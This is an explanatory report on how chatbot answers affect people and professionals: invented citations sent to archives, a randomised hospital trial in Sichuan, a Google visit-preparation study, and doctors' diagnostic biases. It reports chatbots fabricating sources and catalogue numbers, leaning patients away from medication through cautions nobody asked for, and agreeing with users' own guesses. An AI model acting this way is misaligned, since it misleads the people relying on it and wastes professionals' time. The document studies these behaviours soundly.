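Some schools now show pupils that chatbots can be wrong. For *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy*, Gecker and Bynum (2026) watched a training session for teachers in Charleston, South Carolina, at which the instructor asked an AI tool for a map of the world. The map labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth". The teachers laughed, and the instructor recommended the demonstration for any class that trusts AI too much. The demonstration shows that the tool makes mistakes, but pupils could also conclude that AI mistakes are easy to spot,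 when the ones most likely to mislead them look as credible as a good textbook.

*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to a chatbot's replies. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that contained faulty logic. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers, but the effect on learning was mixed, perhaps because a warning on every reply doesn't help learners tell which replies are wrong.

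### Looking for records that never existed

Invented references were among the errors students mentioned most in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), which draws on comments from 63 students. This is probably because they are the easiest to catch. A student only has to look for the article, and one who can't find it may ask a librarian.

The Library of Virginia, the state's library and archive, estimates that chatbots generate 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*. Sarah Falls, who is in charge of researcher engagement there, says that some of these questions concern invented sources but doesn't say how many. The staff presumably based the 15% estimate on the style of the emails. The library wrote in 2026 that the number of such questions was increasing and that some led to time-consuming,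 fruitless searches.

Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at Michigan State University's libraries, says in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* that before ChatGPT, she could be relatively sure that a citation someone sent her existed, even if it was hard to get. Now some patrons arrive with an answer and want her to verify it.

In December 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives historians use heavily, warned the public in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms. Vergano gives the example of an "International Humanitarian Digital Repository". The ICRC adds that generative AI always produces an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. That is too strong, since some current models often decline to answer, but archivists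 rarely learn which model a patron used.

Marta's journal article is fairly easy to check, since a real article shows up in databases and in other people's footnotes. A letter from 1863 may exist in only one copy. Archives often catalogue a box or a whole collection without listing every sheet, so an archive could hold the letter without listing it. Someone might also have misfiled it, or another institution might hold it. Falls says that for her staff "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist".

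A small calculation shows how much the type of source matters. Suppose that a librarian starts out thinking that a reference is as likely to be real as invented, and that her search would find a real item with probability *s*. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the item exists anyway is

(1 − *s*) ÷ (2 − *s*)

For a published article, *s* might be 0.99, which leaves about a 1% chance that it exists. For an unlisted letter, *s* might be 0.6, which leaves 29%. If the archivist could do a second, independent search that was just as good, the chance would fall to about 14%, but the search would take another afternoon. These numbers are invented, but an archivist who wanted to be as sure about the letter as about the article would have to do several times the work to look for something that probably isn't there.

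Marcyk tells patrons she cannot prove definitively that an article doesn't exist, but that if it were real, "here's where I'd expect to find it, and I'm not seeing it".

Some patrons may not accept this. The ICRC states in its notice that a missing reference does not mean it is withholding information, which suggests that some people suspect it of doing so. The suspicion is hard to answer, because an archive that was hiding a document would also report finding nothing. A patron who has a catalogue number and a description of the contents may think the chatbot is better informed than the archivist. Nobody seems to have counted how often patrons react this way.

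The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to vet their sources and disclose which ones came from AI. Falls says it will probably also have to limit the time its staff spend on verification. A limit is fair to others waiting for help, but a librarian who stops early will sometimes give up on a document that exists. Its citation may be incomplete, which the ICRC lists among the ordinary reasons a reference cannot be found, or a chatbot may have garbled its number.

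### How soon someone can show that a belief is false

Marta's beliefs differ greatly in how soon anyone can test them.

| Belief | What would show that it is false | How long it takes | What may remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| This article exists | The catalogue and the journal's contents page | Minutes | Almost nothing |
| This letter is in the archive | A search of the catalogue and the boxes | Hours or days | Whether it is somewhere else |
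| The law says this | The statute, and sometimes later rulings | Minutes to hours | How it applies to her |
| I can deduct this expense | Tax guidance, then an inspection if there ever is one | Minutes for the rule, perhaps years for her case | Whether the authorities would have accepted it |
| This is what the statistical term means | A well-chosen question in class | Minutes, if the teacher thinks to ask | Whether she falls back into the error later |
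| I have carpal tunnel syndrome | An examination, and perhaps a nerve test | Minutes to weeks | Some uncertainty, because tests have errors too |
| I will win in court | The ruling | Months or years | Whether she was wrong or unlucky |

The kind of claim matters more than the profession, since the librarian has the easiest task with the article and a much harder one with the letter. Anyone who has a text can quickly check a claim about what it contains. Checking a prediction requires waiting for the outcome, and even the outcome often doesn't settle it. If Marta's lawyer gives her a 30% chance and she wins, he was not necessarily wrong, because people with a 30% chance should win three times in ten.

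False beliefs that take the longest to disprove also have the most time to do damage. A student who learns the same afternoon that an article she cited doesn't exist loses only a footnote, but a client who is sure of winning can turn down a reasonable offer and spend money on the case for a year before a judge decides it. Until then, the lawyer has only his own judgement to counter what the chatbot told the client.

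Many disputes settle before a court rules. If Marta accepts $10,000, she will never find out what a court would have given her, and she may well go on believing that she had a very strong case and a timid lawyer.

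## What does consulting a chatbot first change in a medical visit?

People who ask a chatbot before an appointment tend to be younger than those who don't, and they may also be more worried or more sceptical of doctors, so the chatbot may not be the reason if their visits turn out differently. One solution is to assign chatbots at random, as the economist Yuyu Chen and colleagues did in June 2025 at a public hospital in Sichuan, in south-west China. They published the results in July 2026 as *Directional AI Advice*.

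### Offering a chatbot at random

The hospital's outpatient doctors handle about 900 visits a day. Patients book directly with a specialist, without advice from a family doctor, and the average consultation lasts about nine minutes. The patients in the study averaged 45 years old and 44% were farmers, so probably few of them had used a chatbot much.

The researchers first randomly assigned 117 of the 179 physicians to an "exposed" group and the other 62 to an "unexposed" group, whose patients never got the chatbot. Then, each time a patient booked online with an exposed physician, the patient had an even chance of receiving a link to the chatbot. The link arrived immediately after the booking, about a day before the visit on average, and the hospital sent a separate message encouraging the patient to use it. The physicians did not know about the experiment while it ran.

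Comparing patients of the same physician, with and without the link, shows the effect of offering it. Comparing patients without the link across the two groups of physicians shows whether seeing AI-informed patients changed how physicians treated their other patients.

The main analysis covers 11,666 completed visits with exposed physicians, 5,828 with the link and 5,838 without. It leaves out children and the third of patients who walked in without an online booking. Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits with the link, or 17.1%. Younger people, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to use it.

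### What the chatbot told patients

A start-up built the chatbot on a widely used type of general-purpose model and adapted it for health. Two-thirds of the patients' messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong. Most conversations (81.5%) consisted of one message and one reply.

Patients mentioned ordinary medication in 11.4% of their messages and diagnostic tests in 8.5%, while the chatbot mentioned each in nearly 60% of its replies. The researchers had GPT-4o label each of the chatbot's mentions by whether the chatbot recommended the drug or test and whether it gave a caution.

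| What the chatbot mentioned | Recommended, no caution | Recommended with a caution | Caution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 94.5% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| General medication | 19.1% | 44.2% | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Antibiotics | 7.8% | 13.4% | 74.2% | 4.6% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 3.8% | 3.8% | 87.0% | 5.3% |

The chatbot gave a caution in 69.7% of its mentions of general medication, 87.6% of those of antibiotics and 90.8% of those of traditional Chinese medicine. Each figure is the sum of the two caution columns.

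This is directional advice, leaning towards tests and away from drugs. Unlike hallucination and sycophancy, it can be true in every sentence. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells Marta that anti-inflammatory tablets can irritate the stomach and that a nerve test would show where the trouble is. A developer who read the log would find nothing wrong, because the lean appears only when someone tallies the advice across hundreds of replies. Marta, who reads one reply, may come away feeling that she needs a test and should be wary of pills.

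The table makes the lean look slightly stronger than it was. When the chatbot mentioned general medication, it recommended it 63% of the time, usually with the sort of warning a pharmacist would give. The labelling rules also counted a test as recommended even when the chatbot only listed it and its purpose, or advised a blood count only if a fever lasted beyond the third day.

Chen and colleagues also sent the patients' opening messages to six other models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.5-plus) to check whether they too recommended tests more readily than medication. All six did, recommending tests without any caution in 92% to 99% of mentions and medication in 10% to 56%. GPT-4o had the highest rate for medication, partly because the labelling counted phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe" as recommendations. When the researchers ran 100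 messages through the whole process twice, about a tenth of the labels changed, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between tests and medication is much too wide to be noise.

### Fewer prescriptions and more tests

The effects below are based on the hospital's records of the visits. They compare patients who received the link, whether or not they used it, with patients of the same physicians who did not receive it.

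| Outcome of the visit | Average | Effect of offering the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | 4.6 points lower |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | 2.2 points lower |
| Antibiotics | 13% | 1.5 points lower |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | 2.7 points higher |
| Return visit within two weeks | 16% | 1.2 points lower (borderline) |

Patients spent less on drugs and probably more on tests, with no detectable change in total spending. The average bill was 206 yuan, and the estimated change was a fall of half a yuan, with a margin of error of about 14 yuan, so total spending could have risen or fallen by up to 7%.

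Prescribing changed in line with the chatbot's advice. Prescriptions for traditional Chinese medicine and antibiotics, which the chatbot warned about most, each fell about 12% from their usual level. The share of visits with any prescription fell by about 5%.

However, the researchers randomised access to a chatbot and did not vary its lean. A chatbot with balanced advice might also have reduced prescribing, for example by helping patients describe their symptoms so clearly that the doctor saw no need for an antibiotic. To separate the two explanations, the hospital would have needed to give a third group a chatbot without the lean.

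The idea of directional advice may also have come after the data were collected. The trial's public registration, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025), describes a test of whether a chatbot can improve the quality of medical services and does not mention directional advice. It lists the length of visits and the doctors' notes among the primary outcomes, but the published results include neither. The hospital's records of visit length might have shown whether the Saudi doctors were right that AI-informed patients take up more time.

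### From the offer to the use

Most patients who got the link ignored it, so the effect on those who used the chatbot must be larger than 4.6 points. Imagine 1,000 patients with the link and 1,000 without. About 46 fewer patients in the first group leave with a prescription, but only 171 of them used the chatbot. If the link made no difference to the other 829, the whole effect comes from those 171:

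effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ share who used it = 4.6 ÷ 0.171 ≈ 27 percentage points

The same step turns the 2.7-point rise in testing into about 16 points. This method, called instrumental-variable estimation, uses the random offer to measure the effect of use. The 95% confidence interval for prescriptions is about 19 to 34 points.

The 27 points apply only to people who use a chatbot when their hospital offers one. They don't measure how a 70-year-old farmer who ignored the link would have reacted. They also may not hold for someone who opens ChatGPT at home without anyone suggesting it, since that person may be more determined or have already made up their mind.

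The calculation also assumes that the link had no effect on people who did not open it, which could be false. According to the registration, the hospital would prompt patients who received the link to learn about their condition and prepare for the visit. Some may have done so with a search engine or another chatbot. Any prescriptions they did not receive as a result would count towards the 46, which would make 27 too high. It is also a large effect for what was usually one question and one answer. The 4.6-point figure is safer because it does not depend on this assumption.

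### Which doctors went along with it

After the experiment, 171 of the 179 physicians answered a survey. Among those who rated the medical knowledge that patients get from outside sources as "very helpful", the offer of a chatbot reduced prescriptions by about 10 points and increased testing by about 9. Among the rest, prescriptions fell by 3.5 points and testing hardly changed.

Doctors who strongly agreed that patients should closely follow their recommendations changed their prescribing less, though it still fell by about 3 points. They answered the survey after a month of seeing AI-informed patients, which could have shaped their opinions. Those patients could not have affected the doctors' earlier prescribing records. Prescriptions for traditional Chinese medicine fell by 2.8 points among doctors who had prescribed more of it than was typical for their department, and by 0.5 points among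 the others.

In the earlier research on internet searches, doctors who took an interest in what patients had found seemed to be better listeners. The Sichuan results suggest that listening this way is also a risk, because a receptive doctor can act on a false belief as easily as on a true one.

The additional tests have two likely explanations. Patients may have asked for them and receptive doctors agreed, or doctors may have ordered them to protect themselves against patients who seemed ready to complain. Chen and colleagues favour the first because the increase came from receptive doctors, but they acknowledge that their design cannot directly separate the two. Miao and Wang (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Professional Decision-Making*, registered an experiment for 2026 that may help, in which trained actors bring diagnostic suggestions from AI to doctors to see whether the doctors adopt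 or resist them.

Doctors in Sichuan probably knew about the chatbot more often than doctors usually do. Of the patients who used it and answered a survey, 80.6% said they had told their physician. In the Polish survey, most people who had used AI before a visit had not told their doctor. Only 13% of the Sichuan patients responded, and patients who answer surveys may also be more open with their doctors. Still, when the hospital sent them the chatbot, patients have much less reason to fear that their doctor will react badly.

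### What patients and doctors thought of the visit

In the survey, 83.3% of patients who had received the link were very satisfied with their visit, compared with about 86% of those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients with the link were also a few percentage points less likely to describe communication as very smooth. The clearest difference was that 84.5% of them intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of patients without the link.

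Doctors had a better impression of the communication. In the exposed group, 36.7% said it was very smooth, compared with 30.6% in the unexposed group, and 24.8% said patients described their symptoms very clearly, compared with 19.4%. But like the patients, they rated compliance lower in the exposed group.

Patients and doctors could both be right about the communication. Someone who has had a long, patient answer from a chatbot may feel hurried in a nine-minute consultation, while the doctor is pleased that they get to the point. But the disagreement may not be real. The doctors were judging all their patients, fewer than one in ten of whom had used the hospital's chatbot, and with only 171 doctors the gaps amount to a handful of people. Still, the exposed doctors seem to have noticed something, since they guessed that a quarter of their patients had used AI, while the other group guessed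 16%.

The fall in compliance did not appear in the hospital's records. Patients with the link bought the prescribed drugs and completed the tests as often as everyone else. The records can't show whether they took the drugs at home.

### What lasted after the month ended

The doctors' habits did not change. During the experiment, patients without the link received much the same care from exposed and unexposed physicians. When the experiment ended, the difference in prescribing and testing between the two groups disappeared immediately, even for doctors who had seen dozens of patients with the link.

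The change may have lasted longer in some patients. The researchers followed them from October to December 2025, three to six months later. Those who had received the link were as likely as the others to leave a visit with a prescription, but their visits were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test. The difference is borderline, and the patients may have kept using other chatbots. If it holds up, patients' belief that they should have a test lasts longer than their wariness about drugs.

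### Whether fear of lawsuits explains the lean

Chen and colleagues attribute this tendency largely to developers' fear of legal liability. A patient who has a bad reaction to a drug the chatbot recommended might sue, but nobody is likely to sue over an unnecessary blood test, and the developer doesn't pay for the test. The researchers point to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published guidelines for its models, which lists protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. OpenAI kept that goal in the October 2025 version.

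But the goal listed just above it is to prevent serious harm to users, and OpenAI gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of a mistake to avoid. A developer who cared only about patients would also make a chatbot cautious about drugs, since a chatbot can't examine patients and often has no record of what else they take. Chen and colleagues accept that safety and liability both encourage this caution. The training text may also contribute to it, because drug leaflets contain many more warnings than descriptions of blood tests do.

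They also argue that the six models differed too much in their caution about drugs for medical evidence alone to explain it, so design choices must play a part. That is plausible, but the differences don't show that the choices were about lawsuits, and the models also differ in their training data and in how they phrase an answer.

Other evidence also fits the liability explanation badly. The Decoder reports that Anthropic rejects "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability" in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Claude should behave, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 still showed the lean. This is not decisive, because Anthropic warns in the same document that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect its ideals.

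The other is a test of ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu, in which researchers posed as patients with asthma or unstable angina, a dangerous form of chest pain. UNSW (2025) reports that the chatbot ordered unnecessary laboratory tests in 91.9% of 384 consultations, which matches the Sichuan results. It also recommended inappropriate drugs in 57.8%, the mistake a developer worried about lawsuits should most want to prevent. DeepSeek and Qwen are also Chinese, and both leaned away from drugs, so less fear of lawsuits among Chinese developers may not explain ERNIE Bot's recommendations.

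Many chatbots therefore seem to lean towards tests, but they vary more in how cautious they are about drugs. Concern about liability may contribute to the lean towards tests, but nobody has isolated its effect. A developer could do so by comparing the same model with and without the training that makes it cautious, and by asking the people who designed that training what they were worried about. The reason for the lean matters less to the doctor than knowing which way the chatbot has probably swayed the patient.

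### Whether less prescribing is a harm or a gain

The argument that patients benefited is that they were prescribed fewer antibiotics and less traditional Chinese medicine. Earlier research has found that doctors in China prescribe too many antibiotics, which encourages resistant bacteria, and the evidence for traditional Chinese medicine is less standardised than for other drugs. The reductions were largest among the doctors who had prescribed these treatments most. If a patient went home without antibiotics for a cold because a chatbot had told her they wouldn't work, her belief was true and she benefited from it.

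But no one reviewed the cases to see which of the missing prescriptions patients had needed. The share of visits with any prescription also fell by 4.6 points, more than the falls for antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine combined (3.7 points). Prescriptions for other drugs may also have fallen, although the difference is within the margin of error.

The small drop in return visits is mildly reassuring, since patients who had gone without a drug they needed would often have come back. But the evidence is weak, because the drop is not statistically significant under a stricter calculation, and some patients may have gone to another hospital or given up, especially those who faced a long and expensive journey.

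The additional tests are just as hard to judge, because some will have found an illness early while others will have cost money or turned up a harmless abnormality that led to more tests.

Chen and colleagues decline to say whether patients were better off overall, which seems right. The answer also depends on where the patients live and what is wrong with them. Nudging patients away from drugs may help in a hospital where 87% of visits end with a prescription, but it could seriously harm someone who needs a drug every day and feels no different without it, as is common with cholesterol medication.

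The experiment recorded what the chatbot wrote and what the doctor ordered, but it also did not record what patients believed when they arrived. Some of the missing prescriptions may be due to patients' unfounded fears about side effects, and others to a sound understanding of what antibiotics do.

### A chatbot built to prepare patients for the visit

The Sichuan chatbot mostly answered the question patients typed, while Google has tested one designed to help patients prepare for a visit. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of chatbot in the Google Health app between November 2025 and May 2026. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their hidden instructions.

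The plain version answered health questions and kept a summary. The preparation version also followed a plan in which it asked about the visit and the symptoms, explained what the doctor was likely to do, answered general questions and helped the user choose what to ask. Four in five participants got the preparation version, in a standard or a more concise form. Because the two forms gave similar results, the researchers combined them.

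Participants rated the experience right after the conversation. Three primary care clinicians, who did not know the study's design, separately rated 272 of the completed conversations.

| Measure | Plain chatbot | Preparation chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patient felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patient felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Patient was satisfied with the tool | 62.0% | 74.0% |
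| Clinician found every step comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinician found the advice fitted the patient | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Clinician found every step medically safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |

The difference in safety could easily be due to chance. The other differences are statistically significant, and they suggest that better instructions can improve a chatbot without a better model. The preparation chatbot was weakest at gathering context, which the clinicians found comprehensive in 74.6% of its conversations, compared with 63.9% for the plain chatbot. In the Oxford trial too, part of the problem was that the model never received important facts.

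The groups may have differed despite randomisation, because most of the 5,960 people randomised never started and further exclusions left only 802 in the analysis. In the preparation group, 35.2% of the remaining conversations concerned a specialist visit, compared with 22.7% in the plain group. The results for feeling prepared, knowing what to ask and satisfaction largely held after adjusting for such differences. The study excluded mental health, sexually transmitted infections and pregnancy, and Google's parent company funded it.

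Patients' ratings did not track clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. A patient could feel well prepared after a conversation that a clinician rated poorly, so the 73.8% does not measure how many actually were.

Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so it cannot show that using one is better than using none. It also shows little about the visit itself, because only 59 of the people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks later had seen a clinician. Of these, 33 of the 46 in the preparation group (72%) and 9 of the 13 in the plain group (69%) had raised the topics they had prepared.

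The preparation chatbot was also designed to favor less intervention. Tan and colleagues published its full instructions, which included encouraging users to ask whether lifestyle changes could come before medication and whether a less invasive test could come first. The first question resembles the Sichuan chatbot's caution about drugs, and the second adds some restraint about tests. Phrasing the advice as a question may also help. If Marta asks whether she could try a splint before taking tablets, her doctor can explain that the nerve is trapped at her elbow, and she has no diagnosis of her own to defend. It is unknown whether such questions change what doctors prescribe, because Google's study did not record prescriptions or tests.

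## How can a professional find such a belief and judge whether it is wrong?

Most patients who consult a chatbot never mention it, so a doctor who waits to be told will miss most of what they believe. Kirkpatrick, the Adelaide lecturer whose patient had photographed a skin lesion, told InSight+ that she could remember only that patient volunteering that they had used a chatbot, but that people are quite upfront about it when she asks.

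That is one doctor's experience, and nobody seems to have measured how many silent patients would speak up if asked. The experience fits the earlier research on web searches, in which patients found it easier to be open when the doctor raised the subject. Asking takes a few seconds, so it is worth doing even though the evidence is limited.

Kirkpatrick's question is "Have you used AI to help support you in this?" A patient could say no because she doesn't count AI summaries in search results, or because her daughter asked the chatbot for her. Asking "Have you or anyone in the family looked this up, or asked a chatbot?" would probably identify more of these patients.

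### Four questions about the conversation

A doctor learns little from hearing only that Marta used ChatGPT. In The Medical Republic's *Here is what Claude did not know*, a doctor suggests replying to an AI diagnosis with "Tell me everything you told it." Kirkpatrick asks what patients typed and why. David Fraile-Navarro, a GP whose team repeated the ChatGPT Health test, asks patients to bring the conversation so they can read it together. This advice and the research on how conversations go wrong suggest four questions.

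| Question | What Marta's doctor might learn | What her lawyer might learn |
|---|---|---|
| What did you ask? | She named carpal tunnel syndrome first, so the chatbot's agreement means little. | She asked how much she would win before asking whether she had a claim. |
| What facts did you give it? | She never said which fingers go numb. | She never said which state she lives in. |
| What did the full answer say? | It mentioned the elbow near the end. | It warned that a signed arbitration form could keep her out of court. |
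| What have you done about it? | She has worn a splint for a week and stopped taking a tablet. | She has emailed her employer a threat to sue. |

The published advice is mostly about the first three, but the last can be the most urgent, as with the Florida patients who stopped their cholesterol medication. If Marta has stopped a drug she needs, her doctor has to deal with that today and can leave the splint for later.

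The conversation itself is better evidence than Marta's memory of it. People in the Oxford trial left much of what the chatbot told them out of their own conclusions, so her summary may omit the sentence that would have helped her. But reading a long conversation could take the whole appointment, and it may contain things she would rather not show anyone. She could instead read out her first message and the chatbot's main answer. A lawyer has another reason to ask early, because a client may be pasting confidential advice into the chatbot, as Allan Ritchie's client did.

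It also helps the doctor to know why Marta asked a chatbot. Robert Shpiner, a physician at UCLA, has written that people are drawn to chatbots more because they are available than because they are wise, Patient Care Online (2026) reports. If Marta asked at three in the morning because her hand had woken her, the doctor has learned about a symptom. She may instead have asked because the next free appointment was a month away, which would explain why she will probably ask a chatbot again.

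None of these ways of asking seems to have been tested in a trial. InSight+ reports what experienced doctors recommend. In *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) propose a more formal approach, drawn from 21 sources. They want clinicians to check what went into the system, what it left out, and whether the output fits the history and the examination. They say that the framework still needs validation and that they have not shown it to be effective. A separate guide, AWARE, is for interviewing patients whose chatbot may have strengthened a delusion.

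### Clues in how a patient talks

Some doctors think they can hear when a patient has been talking to a chatbot. Awesome Capital's *ChatGPT in Your Clinic* (2025) retells a case that Kumara Raja Sundar, a family physician in Washington State, described in the medical journal *JAMA*. A woman came in feeling dizzy and said it was "not vertigo, but more like a presyncope feeling". Presyncope is the sense of being about to faint. She suggested a tilt table test, in which staff strap the patient to a table, tip it upright and monitor her heart rate and blood pressure.

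Few people talk like this without help, but that help may not have come from a chatbot. She may have worked as a nurse, had a sister with the same complaint, or heard the word from another doctor.

A polished phrase may also have started with one doctor and reached the next after the patient discussed it with a chatbot. For *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 25 patients kept diaries for four weeks about how they used chatbots while seeking care, and then gave interviews. The chatbots helped them make sense of medical jargon and communicate with their clinicians. The paper also cites earlier work in which language models helped patients put their symptoms into words. Because the study recruited people in order to observe their chatbot use, it shows that chatbots can help in these ways but not how common such help is.

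This kind of coaching may well make a description more accurate. It may also remove details that did not fit the chatbot's first idea, and the doctor cannot tell which happened from the phrase alone. Plain speech does not rule out coaching, because a chatbot will write plainly if the user wants that, as one person in the JUSTICE study did.

Suppose that 30 of a doctor's next 100 patients have consulted a chatbot. Nine of the 30 use a textbook phrase, and so do seven of the other 70. The phrase is then three times as common among chatbot users, which is a generous assumption. Even so, a doctor who suspects a chatbot whenever he hears the phrase will be wrong about seven of the 16 patients he suspects and will miss 21 of the 30 chatbot users.

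A story that does not match the examination is a better clue. Marta might describe numbness in her thumb, index and middle fingers, the typical pattern in leaflets on carpal tunnel syndrome. But when the doctor touches her hand lightly, she feels those fingers normally and can hardly feel the little one. This suggests that part of her account is wrong, although people often misjudge where a numb patch is, carpal tunnel syndrome can seem to affect the whole hand, and symptoms that occur only at night may leave nothing to find in the morning. A mismatch is therefore a reason to take the history again, perhaps by asking her to point to the numb area, but it is weak evidence that she used a chatbot.

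A doctor who tells a patient "You got that from ChatGPT" insults her if he is wrong. If he is right, he gives her the reaction that most patients who don't mention their chatbot use say they fear. He may also start to discount what she says, and the woman who reported presyncope may really have been about to faint. Asking "What do you mean by presyncope?" avoids these problems because the question is useful whether she got the word from a chatbot or a nursing degree. Asking every patient about AI, however they talk, removes the need to guess.

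### What a chatbot's suggestion is worth

Once the doctor knows that a chatbot named an illness, he has to decide how much weight to give its answer. Suppose that 2% of patients with a certain complaint have a disease, and that when these patients ask a chatbot, it names the disease for 70% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't.

Of 1,000 patients, 20 have the disease, and the chatbot names it for 14 of them. It also names it for 98 of the 980 who do not have it. So 14 of the 112 people who arrive with this suggestion, or 12.5%, have the disease.

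Odds make the next step easier to follow. The starting odds are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The chatbot is seven times as likely to name the disease when the patient has it as when the patient doesn't (70% ÷ 10%), so the doctor multiplies the odds by seven and gets 1 to 7, which is again a probability of 12.5%.

Now suppose the patient also describes her symptoms in words that closely fit the disease. If the doctor gives her description as much weight as the suggestion, he multiplies the odds by seven again, which brings them to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

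That would be right if she had described her symptoms that way on her own. But the same chatbot reworded them after it had settled on the disease, and it would have done the same for the 98 people who do not have it. The description adds no new evidence, so the doctor has counted the same evidence twice, and the chance is still 12.5%.

In most real cases, the description comes partly from the patient and partly from the chatbot. Her first message is valuable because she wrote it before the chatbot replied.

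The doctor can make a similar mistake without any rewording. The chatbot's suggestion is based on the symptoms the patient typed, so if she tells him the same symptoms and he treats the suggestion as additional evidence, he counts them twice. Once he has taken a full history, the suggestion is mainly useful if it names an illness he had not considered, or if she told the chatbot something she has not told him.

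What she asked also matters. If she proposed the disease herself, the chatbot may agree nearly as often when she is wrong as when she is right. In the last row of the table, the chatbot names the disease for 90% of people who have it and 60% of people who do not.

| What the doctor counts | Odds | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|
| The complaint alone | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| The chatbot's suggestion | 1 to 7 | 12.5% |
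| The suggestion, plus its rewording as separate evidence (a mistake) | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The suggestion, when the patient named the disease first | 3 to 98 | 3% |

The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for Marta's chatbot. But a 12.5% chance of disease makes it hard to set a simple rule about chatbots. The suggestion is a false alarm for seven out of eight patients who bring it, yet each patient's estimated chance of having the disease is six times what it was before. If the disease is dangerous and the test is cheap, the doctor should probably test them all.

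An examination can legitimately raise the estimate to 50%. If the doctor finds a sign that is seven times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, he can multiply the odds by seven, because the finding did not come from the chatbot. This holds only if the chatbot's suggestion did not affect where he looked or how he interpreted what he found.

### How a suggestion sways the professional

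Much research has examined whether a suggested diagnosis affects doctors, but little of it involves chatbots. In the most relevant experiment, published in Spain in 2025, Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues gave doctors written cases and found that a patient's suggestion of a serious illness significantly influenced the diagnosis. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, report the effect as a regression coefficient of 1.396 (p = 0.016). If this comes from a logistic regression, the usual method for a yes-or-no outcome, the suggestion roughly quadrupled the odds.

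Martínez and Martínez accept the result but dispute that anchoring explains it. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information, even if it is irrelevant. An anchored doctor would start from carpal tunnel syndrome and adjust too little when Marta mentioned her little finger. Confirmation bias means looking for evidence that supports an idea and neglecting evidence against it. A doctor with this bias would bend and tap Marta's wrist but never examine her elbow.

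Both doctors reach the same wrong diagnosis, so the diagnosis alone cannot show which bias led to it. The Spanish team also did not record what the doctors suspected before they heard the patient's idea. Martínez and Martínez propose comparing a real suggestion with a meaningless cue, such as telling the doctor that this is the 47th patient of the day. They also propose having some doctors write down their own ideas first, and checking which tests doctors order. A doctor who orders only tests that could support the suggestion is showing confirmation bias.

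They argue that the distinction between anchoring and confirmation bias matters because the remedies differ. Listing several diagnoses before committing to one may be enough to counter anchoring, whereas confirmation bias calls for a deliberate search for contrary evidence. Marta's doctor can guard against both by asking himself what he would find if she were wrong, and then examining her elbow for it.

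A Dutch experiment had a more reassuring result. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022), medical interns each diagnosed six invented cases written as GP referral letters. Two suggested the correct diagnosis, two suggested a plausible wrong one, and two suggested none.

| Average result | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
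|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Number of diagnoses considered | 1.85 | 1.52 | 1.42 |

The differences in accuracy, confidence and time could easily be due to chance. But a suggestion of either kind led the interns to consider fewer diagnoses. Staal and colleagues point out that if an illness takes an unexpected course, it is easier to return to a diagnosis that was already considered. If the splint doesn't help Marta, a doctor who had already thought of her elbow will return to it sooner.

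The experiment is too small to show that wrong suggestions are harmless. The main analysis included only 39 interns, and results varied widely between cases. When the patient had a twisted ovary, six of the 12 interns who got the correct suggestion were right, compared with two of the 12 who got none. In the heart failure case, all 12 interns without a suggestion were right, but only 11 of the 16 with the correct one were. The researchers also asked for the list of diagnoses only after the interns had finished all six cases, so it may not match what they were thinking when they first worked through each case. Interns may also reason more cautiously than experienced doctors, who rely more on recognising patterns.

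Two studies of real or realistic visits give more cause for concern. In *Evidence for anchoring bias during physician decision-making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) studied emergency patients with heart failure who were short of breath. When the triage note mentioned heart failure, doctors were slower or less likely to test for a blood clot in the lung, which can also cause breathlessness and be fatal. UCLA Health quotes Ly as saying that a specific diagnosis can have this effect "even before the physician has met the patient". The study was observational, so patients whose notes mentioned heart failure may have differed from the others in other ways.

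The second study, *How prior spectacle prescriptions shape diagnostic behavior* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), was randomised and sent trained actors to opticians in Shaanxi province in China. The actors brought no earlier prescription, a correct one or an incorrect one. Optometrists who saw an earlier prescription did fewer of the key tests, spent less time and were less accurate, especially when the prescription was wrong. A prescription from another professional carries more authority than Marta's opinion, but a chatbot's answer can look rather like a professional's.

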